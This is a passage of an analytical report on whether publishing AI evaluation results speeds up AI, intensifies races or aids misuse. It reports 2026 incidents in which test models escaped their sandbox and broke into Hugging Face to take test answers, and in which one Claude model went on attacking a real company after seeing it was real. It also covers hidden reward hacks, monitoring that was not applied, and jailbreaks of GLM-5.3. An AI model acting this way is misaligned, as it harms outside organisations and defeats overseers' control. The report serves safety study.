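| None, if it had cancelled half the cost | 2.5 to 5 | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| None, if it had cancelled 90% of the cost | 0.5 to 1 | 0.05 to 0.1 |

The returned time matters a great deal if it offsets nearly all of the harm, but Christiano's conclusion depends mainly on how much developers and governments act on what they learn. If they act only a tenth as much as he hoped, the benefit of sharing the information at best equals the harm in every row.

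### What has happened since 2023

Christiano's claim that faster progress now means slower progress later doesn't look strong so far. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, reported that time horizons had gone from growing about threefold per year before 2024 to about tenfold. It predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November figure is still tenfold. This doesn't refute Christiano, since progress might have been even faster if developers had left more easy improvements for later. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the recent acceleration.

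A bigger problem for the claim is that AI now helps build AI. METR found that Anthropic's internal measure of capability rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. If each model helps make the next one, a day gained early could grow instead of shrinking. Christiano had considered this, and thought that AI doing much of the research would make later time more valuable but also harder to win back, and that the two effects would cancel out.

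The half-day figure also applied to a time when companies spent billions on larger models and, Christiano supposed, perhaps only millions on agents. He noted that the amount given back must average zero across all kinds of progress, so it should be negative where investment is already high. Agents are no longer neglected. By October 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. A test that speeds up agents today probably gives back much less than half a day.

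Christiano was also relaxed about faster agents because he thought they were an unusually safe kind of AI. Agents at the time took steps that a person would approve of, and he thought they might become as useful as people before any serious reward hacking appeared. METR now has to check its test runs for reward hacks with software and by hand, and the accident at Google shows how well a model can learn to leave reward hacks out of its written reasoning.

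His view that later time is worth more has held up better. OpenAI reports that the time its staff spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, and that it rose faster after its models broke into Hugging Face. Researchers can also study much more capable systems than they could in 2023.

The ratio is therefore probably lower for tests published now than in 2023. It could still be well above one, because outside tests seem to speed up AI only a little and the possible benefit is large.

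### Cotra's survey

In September 2023 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, wanted to fund better measurements of what systems built from language models could do in the real world. Cotra expected this work to bring superhuman AI closer, but thought the benefits outweighed that. The benefits included convincing people that such AI might come soon, if that was true, and making it possible to require precautions once models reached certain abilities.

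When anyone in a group can act alone, the most optimistic member may go ahead with something that most of the others think is harmful. To check for this, Cotra wrote to 47 fairly senior people who had worked full-time for several years on reducing existential risk from AI. Thirty replied. Cotra's main question was whether the funding would be good or bad, leaving aside other uses of the money.

| Overall view | Number of people |
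|---|---|
| Positive or leaning positive | 25 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Leaning negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

The respondents were less comfortable than these totals suggest. Only 16 had a positive first instinct, and 11 felt torn or found the question complicated. Most considered their views independent, with 25 rating their independence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Nate Soares was one of the four who had no idea. He agreed that people probably need to see what AI can do, but thought there was a good chance tests would miss the real dangers and give false security. He thought even a good test might not help, because he saw no workable plan for what to do once it found a dangerous capability. He expected developers either to train against their own inspection tools and carry on, or to realise they were in deep trouble and slow down. He preferred to work on firm limits to AI capabilities straight away,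 and thought tests could help set and enforce them.

Oliver Habryka leaned positive about testing, provided that the money didn't pay for much research on advanced agents. He thought a $5 million project to train leading models in many game environments would be bad, but that projects under $1 million were probably fine. He was less sure about interpretability. He guessed that general interpretability research was worth doing, but was very uncertain whether it was even net positive.

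One commenter objected that an independent party should have run the survey. Cotra had a lot of influence over the field's funding, chose whom to ask, and began the message by saying what she wanted to launch. The survey also wasn't anonymous, so people who hoped for grants might have hesitated to criticise the plan. ARC Evals couldn't apply for this funding because Cotra was married to Christiano, who ran its parent organisation.

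The objection is a good reason not to treat 25 out of 30 as a precise measure of opinion. But even if all 17 people who didn't reply were opposed, 25 of the 47 would still have been in favour. Everyone asked worked on existential risk from AI, which is a worse limitation for the present question. The survey shows that most people who feared faster AI accepted this drawback, but not that people with other values would.

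The programme went ahead and produced some of the benefit Cotra had hoped for. By early 2025, the British and American government institutes had used several of the tests it funded, including the cybersecurity test Cybench, on new models before release.

### Dangerous skills and useful ones

Tests of dangerous capabilities should speed up AI less than general tests do. A company gains little by advertising that its model is good at helping make a virus, and a high score may require it to add expensive safeguards. These tests also measure narrow skills, so training on their tasks would improve the model's other abilities less. For roughly these reasons, one respondent to Cotra's survey was even more confident about them than about general tests. Open Philanthropy has since said it prefers tests of specific dangers, such as cyberattacks, to tests of broader skills, such as programming.

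This distinction does not hold for autonomy and research skill. Open Philanthropy lists the ability to do AI research as a dangerous capability, because AI that could do it well might speed up progress beyond society's ability to adapt. Open Philanthropy also notes that developers have strong economic reasons to improve this ability. A model that can work alone for days is both more dangerous if it escapes control and worth more to customers.

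METR's time horizons belong to both categories. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), Rein, of METR, says the organisation measures software and research skills mainly because it worries about AI rapidly speeding up its own development. He says METR would become much more concerned at a horizon of roughly 40 hours, a week of work. If the 27-hour horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach 40 hours about two months after the November results. Investors can read the same number as a sign that AI will soon do a week of paid work.

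Tests of judgment may be harder to turn into training tasks. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers can't easily use such a task for reinforcement learning because an expert has to mark every answer, which also makes the test slow and expensive to run.

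### Data that would settle the question

An evaluator could measure the effect of publishing tasks by experiment. It would choose pairs of similar skills, write tasks for all of them, and toss a coin to decide which skill in each pair to publish tasks for. It would also keep some tasks for every skill private, and a year later it would test new models on everything. Suppose average scores rose as follows:

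| Tasks | Rise in score |
|---|---|
| Published tasks | 40 points |
| Private tasks for the same skills | 25 points |
| Private tasks for skills with nothing published | 22 points |

In this invented example, the 15-point gap between the first two rows suggests that models learned the published tasks. The 3-point gap between the last two rows is the real gain in ability. If those scores normally rise by 2 points a month, publication brought these skills forward by about six weeks. The evaluator would need many pairs, because a 3-point gap could easily be chance. If developers used the published tasks to improve models in general, the scores in the last row would rise too, and the experiment would underestimate the gain.

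Only the developers can show how much they rely on outside tests to decide what to fix. Useful records would show which tests they consult before choosing a training run, whether they have built training tasks that imitate a public test, and how often an outside result revealed a weakness they hadn't already found. OpenAI has called for requiring AI companies to publish signs that AI is speeding up AI research, and companies could include these records in the same reports.

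The effect on investment is harder to isolate. Economists could compare AI companies' share prices just before and after METR releases a surprising result, but much of the money comes from private deals that take months. Investors' internal documents from before those deals would show whether a test result changed how much they invested or only helped them present a decision they had already made.

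## Whether published test results make developers race harder

Published test results can also change how developers and governments treat their rivals. They might spend more, which mainly brings AI sooner, or give up safety to get ahead, which people in all four families of values have reason to fear. Two mathematical models give different results on whether developers who know how capable their rivals are will give up more safety.

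### A race that the best score always wins

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the precipice* (2013), n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and μ, then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so:

score = capability − s

The team with the highest score builds the AI. With probability s the AI works, and otherwise it causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

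A team that drops all safety precautions gains one point. That is a big advantage if capabilities run from 0 to 1, but a small one if they run from 0 to 10, so skill matters more than risk-taking when μ, the top of the capability range, is high.

Each team chooses the safety level that serves it best, given what the others choose. If μ is at least en − e + 1, the probability of disaster is:

- **Nobody knows any team's capability, even their own:** 0. (For smaller values of μ, it is 1 − μ / (en) whenever μ is below en.)
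- **Each team knows only its own:** (en − e + 1)^n / [(n + 1) × μ^n]
- **Everyone knows every team's:** 1 − μ / [e(n + 1)] + (μ − e)^(n + 1) / [e(n + 1) × μ^n]

If two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2 know nothing, each has an even chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety from 1 to 0.99 raises its chance of winning by 0.005, which adds about 0.005 to its expected payoff. But the cut also adds a 0.01 chance of disaster to the half of cases it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The team gains nothing from the cut, so both teams stay completely safe and the risk is 0.

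If each team knows its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of s = x / 2. Weaker teams choose less safety because they seldom win, so they have less to lose by taking risks. The winner is the more capable of the two teams, with an average capability of 4/3. Its average safety is therefore 2/3, and the risk of disaster is 1/3.

If both capabilities are public, the risk of disaster depends only on the gap between the teams. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead. If it chose a safety of 0.5, its rival could win with a safety just under 0.2, and would prefer that to losing. So the leader lowers its safety to 0.3, where the rival could only draw level by giving up all safety and making disaster certain. The leader then wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. The gap is below 1 in three out of four races, and the average risk in those races is 5/9. In the rest, the leader is completely safe, so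 the overall risk is 3/4 × 5/9 = 5/12.

Developers test their own models whether or not anyone publishes the results, so the effect of publication is the increase from 1/3 to 5/12, not from 0.

Closeness explains the difference. When capabilities are private, a high risk requires a weak winner, which means that every team must be weak. When they are public, it only requires the two best teams to be close, however capable they are. As μ grows, the first situation becomes rare much faster than the second:

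| Two teams | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0 | 33% | 42% |
| e = 1, μ = 10 | 0 | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1.5 | 0 | 33% | 30% |

In the last row, the teams care less about losing, and publication makes the race slightly safer. So even in this model, published results are not always harmful. Like Hirshleifer's flood forecast, they do harm when they remove uncertainty that was keeping people cautious.

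### A race with some luck in it

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of this set-up for two rival states but let the state with the lower score win sometimes. If the scores are k₁ and k₂:

chance that state 1 wins = 1 / [1 + exp(−m × (k₁ − k₂))]

Here m is the decisiveness of the race. When m is 0, the winner is random. A state that is 0.5 ahead wins 62% of the time if m is 1, and about 95% if m is 6. If m is infinite, the state with the higher score always wins, as in the earlier model.

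Luck makes it less tempting to cut corners. For two states that know they are equally capable, the formulas give a safety level of 2 / (e × m), capped at 1, which is complete safety. With e = 1, both states stay completely safe as long as m is 2 or less. Their safety level falls to 1/2 at m = 4 and to 1/3 at m = 6.

Luck also makes secrecy more dangerous. A state that knows only that it is weak will take risks in the hope that its rival is weak too. In the earlier model, a stronger rival always beats it, so its recklessness seldom matters. When luck also affects who wins, the reckless state sometimes beats a stronger rival. If it could see that its rival was far ahead, it would have less reason to take risks.

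In the main worked example, where μ is 1.44 and e is 0.9, secrecy is riskier than publication when m is below 6 and less risky when m is above 6. So public knowledge does harm only if a developer with a fairly small lead nearly always wins. This threshold depends on the other values, and nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low early in a technology's development and to rise as the remaining steps become clear. If progress in AI is now as regular as METR's trend suggests, m may already be fairly high.

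Their historical cases show both dangers. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The United States couldn't check this, believed it was behind and rushed to build missiles. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four, so a believable count might have prevented much of the race. But the launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, proved that the Soviet space programme was slightly ahead, and the United States rushed its own satellite into orbit within four months. The researchers picked these cases to illustrate the model, so they don't test it.

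In a shorter account of the work, Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that leading AI companies publish their capabilities and still invest heavily in safety, which the earlier model would not predict. This only mildly supports their own model, because the companies might have invested even more if they had known less about one another. They also warn readers not to rely too much on any one model, including theirs.

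One of their extensions is less reassuring, because if the loser's precautions also affect the risk, each side gets less of the benefit of its own caution and both take fewer precautions. This extension fits AI better than the basic version, since several companies release powerful models and any of them could cause an accident.

A close race may not always be dangerous either. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* models a race that unfolds over time, in which a developer can wait until it understands the technology better. If the rivals are very hostile and the trailing developer is fairly capable, the shared risk falls when that developer catches up, because it no longer needs to gamble.

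### Testing a rival country's models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, tests Chinese models because President Trump's AI Action Plan requires it to. In September 2025, CAISI reported that the best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks than the best model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called the Chinese systems "adversary AI".

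In both race models, a wide public gap should lead developers to take fewer risks, since the leader can be safe and still win, and the laggard has little to gain from taking risks. Lutnick instead promised continued American leadership, and Chinese developers carried on. They had good reason to, because downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January, so coming second was worth a great deal. Both race models have a single winner, which makes them a poor guide to a market in which several developers can do well at once.

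Without a government test, people often have to rely on a developer's own figures. DeepSeek's figures for its V4 Pro model suggested that the model was about two months behind the best American ones. CAISI (2026) put the gap at about eight months, using tests it had chosen in advance, some of them private. That should have reassured an American company that feared a close rival, so publishing the result probably reduced the pressure to race, if it had any effect.

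Later tests showed a narrower gap between the countries, though its size depended a good deal on who measured it and how. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched the overall performance of an American model from six months earlier and the hacking performance of one from four months earlier. UK AISI estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, compared with six to ten in 2025. By October, the gap on one popular benchmark had shrunk to 3%, from 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026).

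Whether a gap of several months is small depends on how much time a developer could save by cutting corners. In both models, one unit of capability is what a team gains by giving up all its safety. Suppose, as an invented example, that skipping all safety work would bring a release forward by two months. An eight-month lead is then a gap of 4 units, and in Armstrong's model a leader stays completely safe whenever the gap is more than 1. On this reasoning, comparisons between American companies, which are often much closer together, are more likely to lead developers to cut corners on safety than comparisons with China.

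### Kimi K3 and the alarm that came before the test

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026. By 20 July the Los Angeles Times' *Chinese AI model rivals ChatGPT, jolting Silicon Valley* (2026) had described an industry taken by surprise, though one analyst called the response an overreaction. David Sacks, who had advised the White House on AI until March, found the model worrying. According to Mediafax's *Kimi K3, noul model AI al chinezilor, zguduie piața*, Sacks complained that American politicians were banning data centres, adding state rules and pushing for federal agencies to license the most advanced models. A columnist quoted in Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* thought China's progress could be a "gift" to American companies arguing against regulation.

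The government test results came out on 23 July, after the alarm, and gave less cause for concern. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, while the best models did so on an average of 20.

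So the dangerous-capability evaluation didn't cause the reaction to K3. But K3 had just topped a public ranking of coding ability, which may have contributed. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that K3 also ranked third in the world on a general index, then fell to ninth by September as American companies released newer models. Such quick changes in rank are weak evidence that a small lead in AI is not yet decisive.

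### Mythos and the answers to it

A stronger case for blaming published results began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company described it as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, so that defenders could fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that these organisations found more than 10,000 flaws.

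Few outsiders could try the model, so most of them knew of its abilities only from what Anthropic published. Commentators in China largely believed the company, according to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*. Some of the responses over the next few months look like racing:

- In June Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, presented a "Chinese version of Mythos" and said that such a tool could not belong only to others, as HotNews.ro's *China anunță că are un model AI la fel de puternic* reports. Zhou also called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon", according to Shen (2026), in *Mutually assured disruption?*.
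- A co-founder of Z.ai promised that China would have a model as good as Mythos by the end of the year.
- France's AI minister wanted Europe to build its own AI cyber-defence. Investor.bg's *Китай може би вече разработва свой Mythos* also reports a German official's warning that some Chinese companies had stopped updating their open models and might be working in secret.

Governments also became more cautious. The United States moved to what ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* calls a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" for advanced models, and Beijing considered restricting foreign access to its best ones. Export limits can also be part of a race. The American government ordered Anthropic to stop exporting a weaker version of Mythos, and Zhou complained of "one-way transparency", in which Americans could search Chinese software for flaws while Chinese companies had no comparable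 tool.

That complaint is about a capability and who controls it. If Anthropic had sold the model to everyone without publishing any scores, customers would soon have discovered what it could do. If it had kept the model secret, rivals would have had nothing to react to until word got out. So rivals probably reacted when they did because of the announcement, but cared so much because of the capability. China's minister of state security was still naming Mythos as a risk in September, according to Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*.

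### Two weeks of restraint

On 14 August Z.ai, a close rival, warned that its model GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights, the files people need to run the model themselves, for two weeks of safety work (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). It published the model's scores on two hacking tests straight away, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying an open release (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026)).

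Then Z.ai released the weights. Fasano and colleagues, who work for a competitor, used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. On one set of exploit tasks, the model succeeded 50 times in 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). So a developer close to the leaders took some precautions, then irreversibly released a model with weak safeguards. Nobody knows whether it would have been more careful if neither side had published scores.

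In November, two committees of the US House of Representatives used such results to argue for more competition. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee cite American tests of GLM-5.3 as a reason to stop assuming that Chinese models are safely six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. Their first recommendation is to build an American alternative to China's cheap open models. The tests made this argument more urgent, but the committees began their investigation in April, months before the tests, and their case rests mainly on price and on how many American companies already use Chinese models. Besides competition, they recommend stronger defences and sharing information about threats.

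Information about the two countries' models is also lopsided. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) reports that a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of 857 releases by nine large Chinese companies. The companies may have run tests without publishing the results. Neither race model covers cases where one side reveals much more than the other.

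Published results could also lead developers to pause together. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that a developer whose model fails a dangerous-capability evaluation stop work on it and notify the others, who would pause similar work until everyone has suitable precautions. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that developers should pause if they find sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Competition law may be an obstacle, and none of the 2026 announcements described here led rival developers to pause together. Mythos would have been a natural occasion for a joint pause, but 360 responded to it by launching a product.

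### Observations that would separate the two models

These episodes contain plenty of competition, but they don't show developers giving up safety because a result told them a rival was close. To test for that, researchers would need to track safety effort directly, for example by the days of testing before each release, the share of computing power that goes to safety work, and how hard it is to get past a model's safeguards. With high enmity and capabilities spread widely enough for publication to raise the risk in Armstrong's model, the two accounts predict:

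| What happens | Armstrong and colleagues | Emery-Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A test shows that rivals are close, and small leads often fail to win | Large cuts in safety | Small cuts or none |
| A test shows that rivals are close, and small leads nearly always win | Large cuts in safety | Large cuts in safety |
| Developers start to hide their capabilities | Risk falls | Risk rises, unless small leads nearly always win |

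The models differ in the first and third rows. To know which row applies, researchers need to estimate m. They could do this by checking how often, in past races, the developer that led on private tests was also the first to reach the next milestone. They may soon be able to test the third row if more Chinese companies stop releasing open models, as the German official feared.

Separating the effect of a published test from the effect of the capability itself requires knowing exactly when each became public. CAISI finished testing GLM-5.2 about three weeks after its release, and the joint report on K3 came out one week after K3 did. Changes in safety effort during those gaps can't be due to the official result. The most useful cases are tests that contradict what people already believe, as with DeepSeek V4 Pro. If American companies lengthened their safety testing after learning that a rival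 was eight months behind rather than two, the published result would be the likely cause, since the rival's model had not changed. CAISI could test this more directly by randomly choosing which results to publish immediately and which to hold for two months.

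## Whether tests help misuse or cause accidents

Criminals and hostile governments can read test results too. A result that helps them attack someone does harm under all four families of values. Testing can also cause accidents before anyone publishes the results, as it did at three AI companies in 2026.

### What an attacker could learn from a report

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, catalogues the ways in which true information can do harm. Three of his categories matter most for publication:

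- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all that a skilled person needs. Just showing that something is possible, as with the first nuclear bomb, can encourage others to try it.
- An attention hazard comes from pointing out what works, even if the facts are already public. An attacker has countless options, and a list of the most promising ones saves a long search.

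Evaluation reports usually contain little dangerous data. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which applies Meta's framework for severe risks, is fairly typical. Its biology section covers the broad skills of knowledge and experimental design, names the tests, and gives scores combined over repeated runs. An attacker could learn roughly how good the model is at biology, but not how to make anything. The main risk is therefore an attention hazard, and probably a small one, since people have discussed AI and biological weapons in public for years.

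Reporting a model's surprising success adds an idea hazard. When AISI reported that a model could take over a simulated company network for about $168, some criminals may have learned that such an attack was affordable. Most of the dangerous data is in the material underlying a report, such as the test questions, the records of successful attempts and the methods that got the best performance from the model.

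### A drug-discovery model that looked for poisons

Fabio Urbina and colleagues published the best-known test of this kind in 2022. Urbina and one co-author worked at a company that the organisers of a Swiss arms-control conference had asked how someone might misuse drug-discovery software. The team took a model that normally avoids toxic molecules and made it seek them out. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reports that the model proposed 40,000 toxic molecules within hours, including a known nerve agent.

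The researchers made none of the molecules. The model predicted that many of the new ones would be more toxic than the nerve agent. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* describes how uneasy this prediction made the researchers. They wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line, and decided not to narrow down the list. They published the idea as a warning and withheld the operational details. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of cancer drug research, points out that the exercise showed how easily someone can redirect such a model, but not that the new molecules are toxic.

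Experts disagreed about how much this would help an attacker. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly found that what seemed possible in theory didn't work in practice. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought a quick supply of candidates could still speed a programme up. Both could be right, since a government laboratory staffed by chemists might save some time, while a lone amateur would still have to make the substance.

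There was a good argument for publishing. Urbina's team had spent decades using computers to improve health without thinking of this misuse. Someone looking for a weapon is more likely to think of it, so defenders probably learned more from the warning than attackers did.

### Hazards in the testing itself

Shevlane and colleagues argued for dangerous-capability evaluations in 2023, but also described how they could backfire, including by encouraging developers to race. Other developers could train models on a test's questions. Attackers could apply the evaluators' elicitation methods to similar models. People have also used interpretability findings to remove safeguards from open models. Evidence of a new offensive technology might persuade a government to invest in it.

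A test also becomes uninformative if developers train a model to pass it. Shevlane and colleagues compare doing this deliberately to Volkswagen's rigged emissions tests. Even developers who never train on the test may, over time, favour training methods that produce models good at looking safe if they discard every model that fails.

Some evaluators deliberately train a model to be dangerous so that they can study it. Shevlane and colleagues distinguish doing this with standard methods from inventing a new way to create a dangerous ability. They think the latter is arguably comparable to gain-of-function research in virology, where scientists give a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily, to learn what to prepare for. If the virus escapes, it could cause the disaster the research was meant to prevent. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that the AI equivalent may need very high security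 and a demanding risk assessment.

The comparison doesn't fit most capability tests, which measure what a model can already do. It fits better when researchers create the trait they want to study, as Lamerton and Roger did with their secretly loyal models. Someone developing a test for spite may likewise need to train a spiteful model to check that the test works. AI is harder to contain than a virus in that a thief can copy a model perfectly in minutes, but easier in that a large model needs a lot of computing power to run.

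AI is also changing gain-of-function research. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* discusses reviewing the risks and benefits of such research in advance, and notes that models can increasingly predict results that once required animal experiments. Rules that apply only to physical laboratories could therefore miss some of the risk.

### The accidents of 2026

Shevlane and colleagues warned that a badly run test of whether a model could spread to other computers might let it spread. The closest example at the time was a mild one from a test of GPT-4, in which evaluators used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs.

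In July 2026 a test did much more damage. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws, and had turned off many of the safeguards it uses for customers. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the models had used a previously unknown flaw to escape their isolated environment and reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's answers and broke into its systems to get them.

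The models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Inside OpenAI they read 956 stored secrets, including login details for a security monitoring tool. In *An OpenAI test model escaped and broke into a real company’s servers* (2026), Gold compared the escape to an engineered virus getting out of a containment laboratory and turning up next door.

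Hard tasks were part of the cause. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly before the incident. The agents rarely gave up. During the break-in, 93% of the tasks they discussed on an improvised message board were among those 198. Some agents refused to take part because they saw that the others were attacking a real company.

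Testing was only partly to blame. Agents had already begun to exchange unauthorised messages and reach the internet during training in May, so the behaviour would have existed without the test. But the test required break-ins and left out the usual protections. When OpenAI later ran the same test with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. The company found that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning, which it hadn't applied to these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. A security tool did flag suspicious activity on 27 June, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue.

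OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) gives the details. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error involving Irregular, an outside testing company, had left a connection open. One model attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and carried on even after recognising that the system was probably real. Another stopped once it realised its mistake. Two of the organisations hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic told them.

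Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into an outside service because of the same kind of error, as Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*. Irregular stressed that this model hadn't escaped from anything.

A setup error is fairly easy to prevent, since an evaluator can check for an open connection before starting. OpenAI's accident is more worrying because its models used flaws that nobody knew about, which no checklist can cover. Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos told IT Brew (*OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox—and caused chaos*) that such a test should run on machines with no physical route to the internet. The low rate at Anthropic is only mildly reassuring, because companies run huge numbers of tests and a more capable model can do more damage with a single open connection.

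How bad the July accident was overall depends partly on one's values. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", paused some of its training and moved staff to safety work, and the accident helped persuade Amodei that companies should slow down. Someone who holds the impersonal view could reasonably think a small accident was worth having if it makes a huge one less likely. People who care most about near-term harms have less reason to accept that trade, especially as Hugging Face suffered much of the harm and never agreed to the test.

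### Protections and their costs

Evaluators can reduce these risks in several ways, and each makes the work slower or harder for others to check.

| Practice | Benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep test questions private | Nobody can train on them or copy them | Outsiders can't find faulty questions |
| Publish only conclusions | Attackers and rivals don't get methods or exact scores | Readers have to trust the evaluator |
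| Give details only to approved people | Other experts can still check the work | Somebody has to vet applicants and pay for the system |
| Test on disconnected machines | Escapes become much harder | Tests take longer and may miss what a model could do online |

Shevlane and colleagues suggest one version of the second practice for reports between developers. A developer would tell the others only that a model had crossed a danger threshold, and would share more once it released the model. This would hide small differences between rivals' models, but it would also give outsiders even less information, and public reporting is often weak already.

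Better containment is also expensive. In late August, OpenAI was still holding its largest planned training run of its kind while it tested its new safeguards, and it reported significant costs and delays to its research.

Secrecy can also draw attention. Bostrom points out that an attacker who discovers that someone tried to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. An evaluator who follows a standing rule about what to withhold reveals less than one who suddenly withholds a single result.

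#### Staged disclosure in practice

A study led by Microsoft shows how the third practice, limited access, can work. Companies that make DNA to order screen orders for dangerous sequences. In late 2023, the researchers began testing whether AI protein-design tools could be used to get around this screening. Working only on computers, they used the tools to generate altered versions of proteins such as the poison ricin. Thousands of these versions went undetected, according to Microsoft's page for the resulting paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025).

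The researchers treated the gap as security experts treat an unknown software flaw, and did not disclose it until there was a fix. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes ten months of confidential work with DNA companies, biosecurity groups and others to improve the screening. The team published in the journal *Science* in October 2025, only after companies had widely adopted the improvements.

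They still had to decide how much to reveal. Some of the officials and experts they consulted wanted full openness so that others could repeat and extend the work, while others wanted restraint. The team settled on a compromise:

1. Anyone can read the paper.
2. The data and code are divided into tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software.
3. A scientist who wants more applies to IBBIS, a non-profit biosecurity organisation, and gives their name, employer and purpose.
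4. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request.
5. Approved scientists sign an agreement, which includes a promise of confidentiality, before they receive anything.

The arrangement also lets IBBIS release material once the danger has passed, and sets out how to hand over the job if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run it permanently, which few academic groups could afford to do. A committee may also trust applicants from famous universities more readily than equally honest ones from elsewhere.

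Whether it is worth waiting for a fix before publishing a gap depends on how quickly attackers would find the gap themselves. Suppose there is a 1% chance each month that an attacker finds and uses it unaided, rising to 5% if researchers publish it. Keeping it secret for ten months then carries a risk of about 10%. Publishing at once would bring in more people to help with the fix, but it would be as safe only if they finished within about two months. Nobody seems to have good estimates of the real probabilities.

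Delaying publication also works only if someone can fix the problem in the meantime. Microsoft's partners could update their screening software. If a test finds that a closed AI model gives dangerous help, its developer can add safeguards before the details come out. But once people have downloaded an open model, nobody can repair every copy, so waiting achieves much less.

### How much attackers gain

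Researchers have mostly studied how much the models help people, not how much the tests do. The two biology studies that CSIS cites found a large benefit for planning and no significant benefit in the laboratory. Stuff, a South African news site, reports that in another study, by Scale AI and the non-profit SecureBio, people with little biology training were four times as accurate on biosecurity-related tasks when they had AI models. About 90% of them had little difficulty getting risky information despite the models' safeguards. Virologists interviewed for *Virologist Opinions* were more sceptical and struggled to explain why someone planning to misuse biology would use AI, since deadly options already exist in nature.

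If a model helps attackers a great deal, a report on that help could also aid them, because they could learn from it which model to use or how to question it. The report presumably makes even less difference than the model when the model's help makes little.

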